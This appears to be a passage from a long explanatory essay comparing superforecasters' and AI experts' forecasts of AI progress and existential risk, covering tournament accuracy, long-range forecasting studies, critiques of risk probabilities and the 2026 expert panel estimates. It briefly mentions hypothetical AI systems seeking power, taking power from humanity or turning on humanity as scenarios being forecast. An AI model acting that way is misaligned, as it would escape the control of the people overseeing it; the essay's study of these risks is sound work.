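| Best score on MMLU | Exam knowledge across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Best score on QuALITY | Understanding long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | Solving six very hard problems set for the world's best school students | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
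| Average | | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Participants gave percentiles for the possible scores on each benchmark and a range of possible years for the Olympiad. The Institute's summary doesn't explain how it turned these into single probabilities, but the natural method is to draw a curve through a person's percentiles and read off the chance of a result at least as good as the real one. For example, the AI experts' median for MATH in 2024 was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%, so they would have given a score of 88% or higher between a 5% and a 50% chance.

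Accounts of the forecast dates differ, which adds some uncertainty. Steinhardt wrote that the benchmark questions asked about 2024 and 2030, while the Forecasting Research Institute later described the forecasts as being for June 2025. The institute may have interpolated between participants' answers for the two years.

The experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on all four questions, but both groups gave each result less than a 50% chance. The experts gave an Olympiad gold medal by July 2025 less than a 1 in 11 chance.

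Both groups also seem to have underestimated how much companies would spend on AI. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* converts the tournament's forecasts into a starting cost for the largest training run and a yearly growth rate. The superforecasters' forecasts gave a starting cost of $35 million and growth of 6.4% to 11%. The experts, who in this case came from every field in the tournament, gave $60 million and 5.7% to 19.5%. The research group Epoch used growth of 34% to 91.4% in its own model. Some participants had argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for years and that faster growth couldn't last.

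A cost of $35 million growing at 11% a year would take ten years to reach $100 million, while $60 million growing at 19.5% a year would take about three. In April 2023, six months after the tournament ended, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. His figure may include more than the final training run, but even at the experts' fastest growth rate, costs would not have reached $100 million that soon.

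### Equal accuracy across all subjects

The 38 questions also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Across all 38, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance between the 50th and 57th person in a line of 100 people ranked by accuracy, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

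Climate technology moved more slowly than either group expected:

| In 2024 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in millions of tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

In both AI and climate technology, specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. On carbon capture, for example, the superforecasters' median was 32 times too high and the climate experts' was 60 times too high. The AI results could mean that AI experts understood their field better, or that specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field and AI happened to progress rapidly. These are only a few questions, and the AI and climate experts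 were different people, so the results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The participants did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants. But the typical participant didn't beat either of the simple methods of predicting no change or extending the current trend.

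This result is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, such as attacks, or about quantities that change slowly. A forecaster who gives an attack a 2% chance will score slightly worse than a method that gives it no chance, unless the attack happens. But predicting no change would have been very inaccurate for the MATH benchmark, where the best score was 6.9% in 2021 and, on a selection of 500 of its problems, over 97% by 2025.

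The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual, which would put it at about the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the median also beat predicting no change, but it didn't beat extending the trend. Combining forecasts can't cancel out errors when nearly everyone errs in the same direction, as participants did on AI.

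### How strongly the results favor the experts

One way to measure the evidence is to divide the probability that the experts gave to each result by the superforecasters' probability. The AI table gives these ratios in its last column. If the four questions were independent, one could multiply them:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

The results were therefore 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Someone who had thought the two groups were equally likely to have the more accurate view of AI progress would now be about 98.5% sure that the experts did.

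But the questions weren't independent, so multiplying the ratios counts one surprise about the general pace of AI four times. The same language models improved on mathematics, exam knowledge and reading, largely because companies trained larger models on more data. If a superforecaster had learned in 2022 that AI would do very well on MATH, she would have raised her forecasts for the other three questions.

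At the other extreme, suppose that AI gets the other three results in any world where it wins Olympiad gold by July 2025. The chance of all four is then the chance of the gold medal, which the experts put at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. The ratio is 3.7 to 1, and the person who started at 50% would be only 79% sure. The real strength of the evidence is probably between 3.7 to 1 and 65 to 1, and closer to the lower end if one general trend drove most of the progress.

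Even that range is rough, because the probabilities seem to be for scores at least as high as the real ones, not for the exact scores. The 38 questions also included indicators of AI progress other than these four. The results still favor the experts on how fast AI would improve.

### Why faster AI closes only part of the gap

If the results convinced a superforecaster that AGI would arrive by 2070, and she reacted as the median superforecaster did in the survey after the tournament, she would more than quadruple her estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100, to 1%. That would still be a sixth of the AI experts' estimate on the same assumption.

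Faster progress makes even less difference to the risk estimate in the Good Judgment project. Its superforecasters already gave an 80% chance that by 2070 people could affordably build AI systems able to plan and seek power. Raising that to 100% and changing nothing else would increase their estimate of the overall risk from 0.21% to 0.26%. They doubted that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity, which has little to do with how well AI does on a school mathematics test.

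Someone who is more worried could reply that the steps aren't so separate. Many skeptics expected people to notice early failures and fix them, which takes time. If AI can go from failing a test to nearly perfect scores in four years, governments and companies may have much less time to react than the skeptics assumed. A superforecaster who accepted this should raise more than her estimate of when powerful AI will arrive. But the benchmark results don't show how much more, because nobody has scored forecasts of how well people respond to dangerous AI. (The Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the long-run risks.)

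### A threshold in biology

Experts can also underestimate AI's progress in their own field. In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of how AI might help people cause epidemics, based on a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Participants predicted when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most of the specialists didn't expect this before 2030. According to the institute, it happened in early 2025.

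This mattered because the specialists' estimates of epidemic risk depended on whether AI passed the test. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI passed. AI had already passed by the time the study came out, so the specialists' answers implied that the risk at that point was closer to 1.5%. They thought strong safeguards could bring it back down to about 0.4%.

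A specialist might reasonably accept less than the full increase. When she gave the 1.5%, she was probably imagining the AI of 2030 or later, which would have had many other abilities. When she learned that a 2025 model had passed, she might conclude that the test was easier than she had thought. But she would still have been wrong by at least five years about a test in her own subject, so her knowledge of virology evidently didn't let her predict how quickly AI would learn it.

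### Forecasts made since the tournament

Some more recent forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers in a survey with AI's performance on five benchmarks. The medians were about right for research engineering (RE-Bench) and very difficult mathematics (FrontierMath), and fairly close for operating a computer (OSWorld) and fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified). The one large miss was on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where AI scored 20 percentage points above the median forecast.

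Some respondents had justified their Cybench forecasts by the benchmark's difficulty, without extending the trend in past scores. This plausibly explains the miss, since even a very hard test becomes easier every few months for systems that are improving quickly.

In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), an AI researcher scored her own predictions for 2026 five months before the year ended. In January, she had forecast how long a software task AI could complete half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes people. By early March, that forecast already looked too low, even though she follows AI closely and had seen several years of other people's underestimates. She had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer she thought she had been wrong about that too, but when she looked more closely she found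 the case more ambiguous.

Extending a trend worked better when the Forecasting Research Institute predicted how well AI would forecast. The Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with people at predicting real events. In October 2024, it reported that AI was still worse than expert forecasters. A year later, its *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended the trend and estimated that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. In 2026, the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably matched them.

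Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes how much the comparison proves. The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in 2024, and the AI systems have since answered different questions, so the scores need a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many questions are about weather, sports or financial data, where quick access to data helps. People also enter several AI systems every two weeks, which makes it more likely that one will come out on top by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are fair. The Institute's latest result partly answers the objection about data, because an AI system now also ranks above superforecasters on prediction-market questions, which more often require judgment about unusual events.

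None of these later checks compares AI experts with superforecasters on the same AI questions. LEAP, the Institute's repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, should eventually allow this comparison. But the Institute introduced it only in November 2025, and many of its questions are about 2030 or later.

### Questions due in 2030

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, lists the shortage of forecasts with known outcomes among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. Language models drafted most of the report under human direction. Another batch of the tournament's forecasts can be checked in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

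The experts gave a yes a 9% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 1%. Someone who began by trusting both groups equally would therefore be 90% confident in the experts' forecast after a yes, but only 52% confident in the superforecasters' after a no. The answer also depends on what one philosopher counts as AGI, so a yes could reflect a generous definition.

Other questions concern AI's effect on the economy, which the two groups disagreed about more sharply than they did about when advanced AI would arrive. These questions cover American spending on computer research and development, the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services, and the share of people in rich countries who are in the workforce. If AI keeps beating expectations on tests while these figures barely change, the superforecasters will have underestimated what AI can do but may have been right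 that it would change the economy slowly.

The 2030 forecasts also cover global temperature and the use of nuclear weapons, and include more on hydrogen costs and carbon capture. Both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030, so the outcome won't show which group was more accurate.

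## Whether forecasting skill carries over to rare events decades away

People who prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the AI experts' 3% often do so because superforecasters have been more accurate about other things. That record is a good reason to give their forecasts more weight on similar questions. But relying on it for extinction by 2100 means assuming that their skill extends to events decades away, though most of their scored forecasts came due within about two years. It also means assuming that their skill holds for probabilities well below 1% and for an event with no precedent.

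Superforecasters don't always beat experts, even on short-run questions. On the 38 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups did about equally well overall, but the experts did better on AI. The main reason to trust the superforecasters over the experts is therefore their older record of forecasting world politics.

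### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Old predictions about the distant future are hard to learn from. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* cites a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. The real figure was about 6.1 billion, but the forecast came without a probability, so nobody can tell whether the forecasters were overconfident. Other old forecasts were hard to word precisely because they concerned technologies that barely existed at the time. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed this evidence for Open Philanthropy, and according to *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, his review leaves open whether people who forecast well over short periods can also do it over long ones.

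One small study used probabilities from the start. In 1988 and 1997, while collecting short-range predictions for *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock also asked a few people to make forecasts 25 years ahead. The last of those forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024).

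Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out at least one test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock and colleagues chose topics where 5% to 25% of cases change over 25 years, so that the task would be neither hopeless nor trivial.

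These are the Brier scores, where lower is better. "Specialists" are people who studied the subject professionally, and "others" are highly educated people who didn't.

| Subject | Years ahead | Always giving the base rate | Others | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders and secession | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
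| | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Forecasts further into the future were less accurate, but both groups still beat the base rate over 10 and 25 years. The base-rate column shows the score from giving every case the frequency with which changes actually happened, which nobody could have known in advance. On nuclear weapons, the specialists beat the base rate easily. They gave an average chance of 72% to the 25-year changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the others.

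The study is encouraging for long-range forecasting, but it doesn't particularly favor superforecasters, who didn't exist as a group in 1997. It compared specialists with generalists, and the specialists did better on nuclear weapons, the one subject where the groups differed. Tetlock and colleagues suggest this was because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while changing a border depends on politics, where knowledge is less reliable. Extinction from AI involves both engineering and politics. What AI systems will be able to do is partly an engineering question, so AI experts might have an advantage there, as the nuclear specialists did. Whether governments would respond in time is more like the border questions, on which specialists had no advantage.

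The study is also very small. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so the specialists' success depends on three countries. The specialists spent only about a minute on each country. To check whether they had been lucky, the researchers rescored everyone as if Iran had built a bomb, and the specialists stayed ahead.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

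| Within | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used a nuclear weapon by 2022, so the specialists, who had given lower numbers, scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse than the others, at 0.85 against 0.73. Their good score is therefore weak evidence that they understood the risk better. It also doesn't help us choose between the groups' forecasts for 50 and 100 years, which were almost the same.

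Tetlock and colleagues extended the trend in errors beyond 25 years to guess how long skill might last. After a little over 50 years, the projected error on borders reaches that of a person who always says 50%. On nuclear weapons, specialists would still do better than that after 100 years. But always saying 50% is a terrible way to forecast rare events, so beating it would show little skill. The tournament's questions about 2100 looked 78 years ahead.

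### Telling 3% from 0.38%

Even a forecaster whose skill lasted for decades would have trouble proving it on very unlikely events. Suppose one person gives an event a 3% chance, another gives it 0.38%, and it doesn't happen. The first had put 97% on that outcome and the second 99.62%, so the result favors the second by:

0.9962 ÷ 0.97 = 1.027

That is hardly any evidence. If the same two people disagreed in the same way about many independent events and none of them happened, the ratios would multiply. To reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the lower forecaster, one would need n events, where 1.027ⁿ = 20:

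n = ln 20 ÷ ln 1.027 ≈ 112

Even if the lower forecaster is right that each event has a 0.38% chance, there is about a 35% chance that at least one of the 112 happens. One event would favor the higher forecaster by 0.03 ÷ 0.0038, or 7.9 to 1, and it would take about 78 more non-events to cancel that out. The events also have to be independent. Asking about a deadly pandemic in each of 112 countries wouldn't count as 112 tests, because one virus could reach all of them.

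*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay from AI as Normal Technology by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a thought experiment with two forecasters. Both know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a probability below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The first forecaster is better by design, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of the first getting the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for Brier scores.

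The numbers are so large because only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and rounding up barely worsens the score even then. If the second forecaster never gives a probability below ε, the expected gap in their average scores is proportional to ε² under the logarithmic rule and ε³ under the Brier rule. The variation in scores due to luck on all the other events does not shrink with ε. The number of forecasts needed grows with the square of the ratio of this variation to the gap, so it is proportional to 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier rule. When ε is 0.01, 1/ε⁴ is a hundred million and 1/ε⁶ is a trillion.

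Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could ever detect a habit of overestimating tiny risks. That is too strong, because in their example the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out. If organisers also ask only about events with a true probability below 1%, the better forecaster gains an average of about 0.0025 per question under the logarithmic rule, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The number of questions needed for a 95% chance of a better score is then:

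(1.645 × 0.05 ÷ 0.0025)² ≈ 1,100

A tournament could ask 1,100 questions about rare events, though organisers would find it difficult to pick the right events without knowing their true probabilities. The results would show who is good at judging ordinary rare events, such as a company going bankrupt within a month of reporting record profits. Someone would still have to argue that this skill extends to forecasting extinction.

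Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that scoring rules push forecasts up. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a higher number. Suppose she thinks the true chance of an event is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 5%. She gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 1.7%, although her middle guess is 0.1%. But 1.7% is her overall estimate after accounting for her uncertainty, so the rule isn't making her exaggerate. The tournament also never scored people's own estimates for 2100.

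### Asking people for very small numbers

Forecasters can only show skill at small probabilities if they can state them. In the 25-year study, people chose from an 11-point scale in steps of 10 percentage points. When some complained, the researchers told them to round down to zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all forecasts were zero. Someone who believed 3% and someone who believed 0.38% would have given the same answer, so the best evidence on long-range skill doesn't measure differences of that size.

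Tetlock and colleagues regretted the scale and recommended another method for future studies. Forecasters would first judge whether the event will ever happen, then give the dates by which it is 25%, 50%, 75% and 99% likely to have happened, assuming it ever does. This lets them give near-term probabilities as close to zero as they like. Karger and colleagues proposed in 2022 that forecasters should also practise on simulated worlds, where they could make many judgments below 1% and learn how accurate they were. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute still listed better methods for low-probability forecasts among its future projects.

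People also have trouble adding up small risks over time. If an event has the same chance f of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A yearly risk of 1% compounds to 63.4% over a century. Averaging the yearly risks would give 1%, and adding them would give 100%. In the 25-year study, most people who started with at least a 10% chance for the first five years raised it too little for the later periods. The nuclear specialists' estimates came closest to the compounding formula.

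Spread evenly over 78 years, a 3% risk is about 1 in 2,600 per year, and a 0.38% risk is about 1 in 20,000. Neither group thought the risk was constant, but these figures show roughly how fine the judgments are. Few people have experience telling such small chances apart, except perhaps in insurance, where there are millions of past cases to count.

### Whether accurate forecasters worried less

The 2022 tournament allowed a more direct test, because the same people had made short-run forecasts and estimated the risks for 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute ranked participants by accuracy on the 38 questions, divided them into four equal groups, and plotted each group's median estimate of each long-run risk. If accurate forecasters were less worried, the medians should have fallen as accuracy rose.

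Forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions, such as the price of hydrogen or the progress of AI, had almost no relationship to their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This test could have missed a modest link. With all 169 participants, a study like this has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.2, and dropouts would lower that chance. To have the same chance of being detected, the correlation would have to be about 0.3 among the superforecasters alone and about 0.5 among the much smaller group of AI experts. The data therefore make a strong link unlikely across the whole tournament, but they are weak evidence about the AI experts alone.

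Luck also makes a real link look smaller. There were only 38 questions, and few people answered every short-run question, so someone could easily rank high by chance. If only a quarter of the variation in measured accuracy came from real differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2.

Scoring forecasters on several subjects together could also have hidden a link between accuracy on the AI questions and worry about AI. People who expected technology to move fast did well on the AI questions and badly on those about hydrogen and carbon capture. If they were also more worried about AI, their good and bad scores would have partly cancelled out. A comparison using only the AI questions would be more relevant, but it would depend on a few results that all reflect the same burst of progress.

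A correlation of zero also doesn't prove that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions. Suppose the true risk were 1%, and skilled forecasters gave estimates close to it while less skilled forecasters guessed anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Skill could then be uncorrelated with how high a forecaster put the risk. But the most accurate forecasters would agree more closely with one another, so the spread of answers within each group matters as much as the median.

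But accurate forecasters in this tournament didn't give lower estimates than inaccurate ones, which weakens the specific argument that superforecasters' low estimates deserve trust because accurate people give low estimates.

The tournament also measured skill by how well participants predicted each other's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2023 that people who did better on this measure gave lower estimates of every kind of risk. When Karger and colleagues proposed the measure, they wanted trust in it to depend partly on whether it helped predict things that can be checked. Skill measured against real outcomes was not linked to lower risk estimates, and the scoring of predictions about other people's forecasts may have favored participants with low estimates whether or not they had any skill. The result based on real outcomes therefore deserves more weight, even though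 it is a null result from a small sample.

### When nothing like it has happened before

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any record could justify a probability of extinction from AI. They describe three ways a forecaster can try to convince a skeptic.

One way to estimate the probability of an event is to count similar cases, as a car insurer does with drivers of the same age in the same city. For AI risk, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as similar cases. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

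Another way to estimate a probability is to work from a theory. They give the example of a story in which Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a suspect at two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel inside one of six plaster busts. Asteroid risk is a real example. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extend the pattern to larger ones, and physics tells them roughly how large an asteroid would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a theory like that for how AI will develop and how governments will handle it.

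The remaining basis for a forecast is the forecaster's own judgment, backed by a record of being right about other things. Narayanan and Kapoor ask the reader to imagine someone brilliant at predicting elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. They argue that the record shouldn't persuade anyone, because elections are too different from alien landings. They think AI extinction is also too different from anything forecasters have been scored on. They point to the range of answers in the tournament as a sign that people were guessing. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 0.25% or less, and a quarter put it at 12% or more.

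They republished the essay in October 2026, after public discussion of these probabilities had grown. In a new preface, AI as Normal Technology clarified that they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and that they think numerical forecasts are generally good. Narayanan advises LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. They object that estimates of existential risk from AI, unlike nearly all other numerical forecasts people see, are "not the result of a validated model or method".

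The 2024 essay says that if one had to choose, forecasting experts would deserve more trust than AI experts, because past research had found that domain experts forecast worse. The tournament's short-run results, published a year later, gave little support to that preference.

Molly Hickman, who worked on the tournament at the Institute before moving to Metaculus, wrote one of the better replies, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argued that everyone makes claims about the future and that numbers make those claims clearer. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and readers will disagree about what "negligible" means.

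One of her examples shows an advantage of using numbers, though she may not have intended it to. She imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, sees a 1% chance of a huge cyberattack that uses AI, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. But a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least ten in a million, ten times the starting estimate. The three numbers can't all be right, and nobody could have caught the mistake if the person had said "tiny", "unlikely" and "quite worrying" instead.

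Hickman also argued that forecasts can be useful without a clear set of similar past cases. In December 2021, when newspapers were printing confident articles on both sides, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecast stood at 34% by 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. This supports trusting forecasters over commentators on an unusual event. But Russia had already invaded Ukraine in 2014, and forecasters could watch troops gather at the border and revise their numbers every day, whereas nobody can do the equivalent for extinction in 2100.

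Her strongest point is that if someone is surprised by AI's progress year after year, that is a reason to doubt them when they dismiss its dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they accept that skill at predicting AI milestones is evidence of skill at predicting further ones. So a forecaster's record is some evidence of how well they can judge the early steps of an argument like Joseph Carlsmith's, such as when dangerous AI systems will become possible. But the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagreed mostly about the later steps, such as whether people would stop an AI system that had begun to seek power, and nobody has a record of predicting those.

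A commenter on the original essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary, or that it would increase the risk, as they also claimed. They had partly answered this in a footnote that put the burden of proof on those who want governments to limit people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't support a low estimate of the risk any more than a high one.

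### Forecasters that can be tested faster

AI systems offer another way to study whether forecasting skill carries over, because they can answer thousands of questions cheaply. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that keeps generating new questions about future events, and by 2026 the best AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on it.

Other comparisons between AI and human forecasters are also close. Many of the best AI forecasters combine a model like ChatGPT or Claude with a "scaffold", a program that leads the model through a long research process. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes a 2026 Metaculus tournament with about 50 questions, in which humans took the first two places and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. On a different Metaculus scale, he estimated that the best AI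 systems would score about 31 in July 2026, compared with 36 for top professionals. AI forecasters are roughly as good as very good human forecasters at ordinary questions, but whether they have overtaken the very best depends on the test.

AI systems' forecasting skill carried over poorly to conditional questions, at least at first. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander they had tested AI systems about a year earlier on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" According to Astral Codex Ten, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and sometimes seemed not to understand what a condition was. The staff expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions. This limits how much AI forecasts can help in the debate about extinction, since all the cruxes in the 2023 collaboration depended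 on conditional forecasts.

Questions about cause and effect are harder still. Suppose an AI system correctly predicts that the US economy will probably be weak in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. A weak economy in 2026 might both help the Democrats win and continue into 2027, so the forecast could be accurate without showing whether electing Democrats hurts the economy. Likewise, an accurate forecast of what the world will look like if governments regulate AI wouldn't show whether regulation makes people safer.

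AI systems, like human forecasters, have tended to underestimate progress in AI. Some of the experts Alexander spoke to saw this as one long run of bad luck, since all AI abilities tend to improve together. Others suspected that good forecasters' usual method, starting from a base rate and adjusting it slightly, works worse for AI than for other subjects. If they are right, that matters for the superforecasters' 0.38% too, because superforecasters are especially inclined to start from base rates. But the method could still be the right one for predicting whether people survive, even if it fails to predict test scores.

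Alexander asked a long-range question, whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the US would halve by 2040. An AI system from the company FutureSearch spent five minutes and $8 of his credits and gave 7%. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The similar forecasts show that the AI systems reason much like a superforecaster, but all three could be wrong together because they drew on similar published information. The answer won't be known for 14 years.

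Researchers might not have to wait decades to test long-range forecasting. One idea is to train an AI system only on information from before a cutoff decades ago and have it forecast the 25 or 50 years that followed. People could score those forecasts the same day, provided that no later information had leaked into the training data.

The Institute's staff are working on another approach, using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. They can replay the same game many times from the same starting point and see how often each result occurs. Real history runs only once, as Tetlock and colleagues point out, so nobody will ever know whether the yearly risk of nuclear war after 1997 was 5% or far smaller. In a game, researchers could count whether a civilisation collapses in 30 of a thousand replays or in four, and so find out whether a forecast of 3% was closer than one of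 0.38%. This would test skill at estimating small probabilities over long stretches of game time. It would be a poorer test of skill at forecasting unprecedented events, because nothing can happen that the game's rules don't allow.

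## Has the gap narrowed since 2022?

In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. When the Forecasting Research Institute put nearly the same question to a larger and more varied group of experts in mid-2026, their median answer was 5%. The superforecasters' median rose only slightly, from 2.13% to 2.4%. The gap has therefore shrunk from almost ten percentage points to 2.6, but this may be mostly because the Institute asked different experts.

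### Who is on the new panel

The 2026 estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people new AI questions roughly once a month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year project that began collecting forecasts in the summer of 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

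Not everyone answers every LEAP survey, or "wave". Of the 277 experts who answered *Wave 2* (2025), fewer than a quarter (63) were computer scientists. The rest were 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. The 2022 figures came from about 30 AI specialists who had volunteered for a contest about existential risk.

Economists may know little about how AI systems pursue goals but a lot about how slowly new technology spreads, and this slow spread was one of the skeptics' main arguments in 2023. Replacing some AI safety researchers with economists would probably lower the median risk estimate even if nobody changed their mind.

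LEAP's panelists also answer without the months of debate that the tournament required. This difference is unlikely to explain their lower estimates. The tournament's experts became less worried about extinction as the debate went on, so one would expect higher estimates from a panel that skipped it.

### Catastrophe estimates, 2022 and 2026

LEAP's ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Greek news site Insider.gr, relaying a Bloomberg article, reported the overall medians for both groups, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) repeats the experts' figures for 2030 and 2050. The table compares these medians with the 2022 medians that Hadshar reports.

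| Chance that AI causes a catastrophe | Asked in | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts | 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts ÷ superforecasters | 2022 | 35 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| | 2026 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

For 2050 and 2100, the gap narrowed almost entirely because the experts' figures are lower. For 2030, it narrowed because the superforecasters' figure is ten times higher, up from one chance in 10,000 to one in 1,000, even though much less time remains. They were forecasting about eight years ahead in 2022 and about four and a half in 2026, so the risk they see per year has gone up roughly 18-fold. But people who think something is very unlikely may not distinguish carefully between probabilities this small.

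The 2026 question was worded a little differently but used practically the same threshold, asking whether more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period would be dead by the end of it. The role AI had to play is less clear, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) calls the event "directly caused by AI" in one place and "AI-related" in another. Panelists mentioned engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, a nuclear conflict made worse by AI, and AI systems turning on humanity. One of the less worried panelists thought that deaths on this scale would probably involve human decisions, with AI in a supporting role. Panelists who counted such cases would give a higher probability than those who didn't.

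The fall from 12% to 5% is poor evidence that AI experts have become less worried, because it may reflect a change in who was surveyed. To find out, the Institute would have to ask the 2022 participants the same questions again. It did this with a few of them in May 2023, and most kept their estimates, but AI has improved enormously since then. The superforecasters' figures are easier to compare because the Institute used the same kind of forecaster both times, though not necessarily the same people.

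The Institute's report on the ninth wave also gives no estimate for extinction, so there are no newer figures to compare with the 3% and 0.38%. In 2022, the AI experts' estimate for extinction was a quarter of their estimate for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was about 18% of theirs. If those shares still held, the 2026 medians would imply an extinction risk of about 1.25% for experts and 0.43% for superforecasters, a threefold gap instead of an eightfold one. But LEAP's experts may well think extinction makes up a different share of the risk. For example, an economist who fears that AI will help terrorists make a virus might expect many people to survive it.

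A better sample also doesn't resolve Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to the method. They wrote in *AI as Normal Technology* that estimates of the probability of existential risk from AI are no more rigorous than they were in 2024, although Narayanan considers LEAP extremely valuable.

### Superforecasters now expect fast progress too

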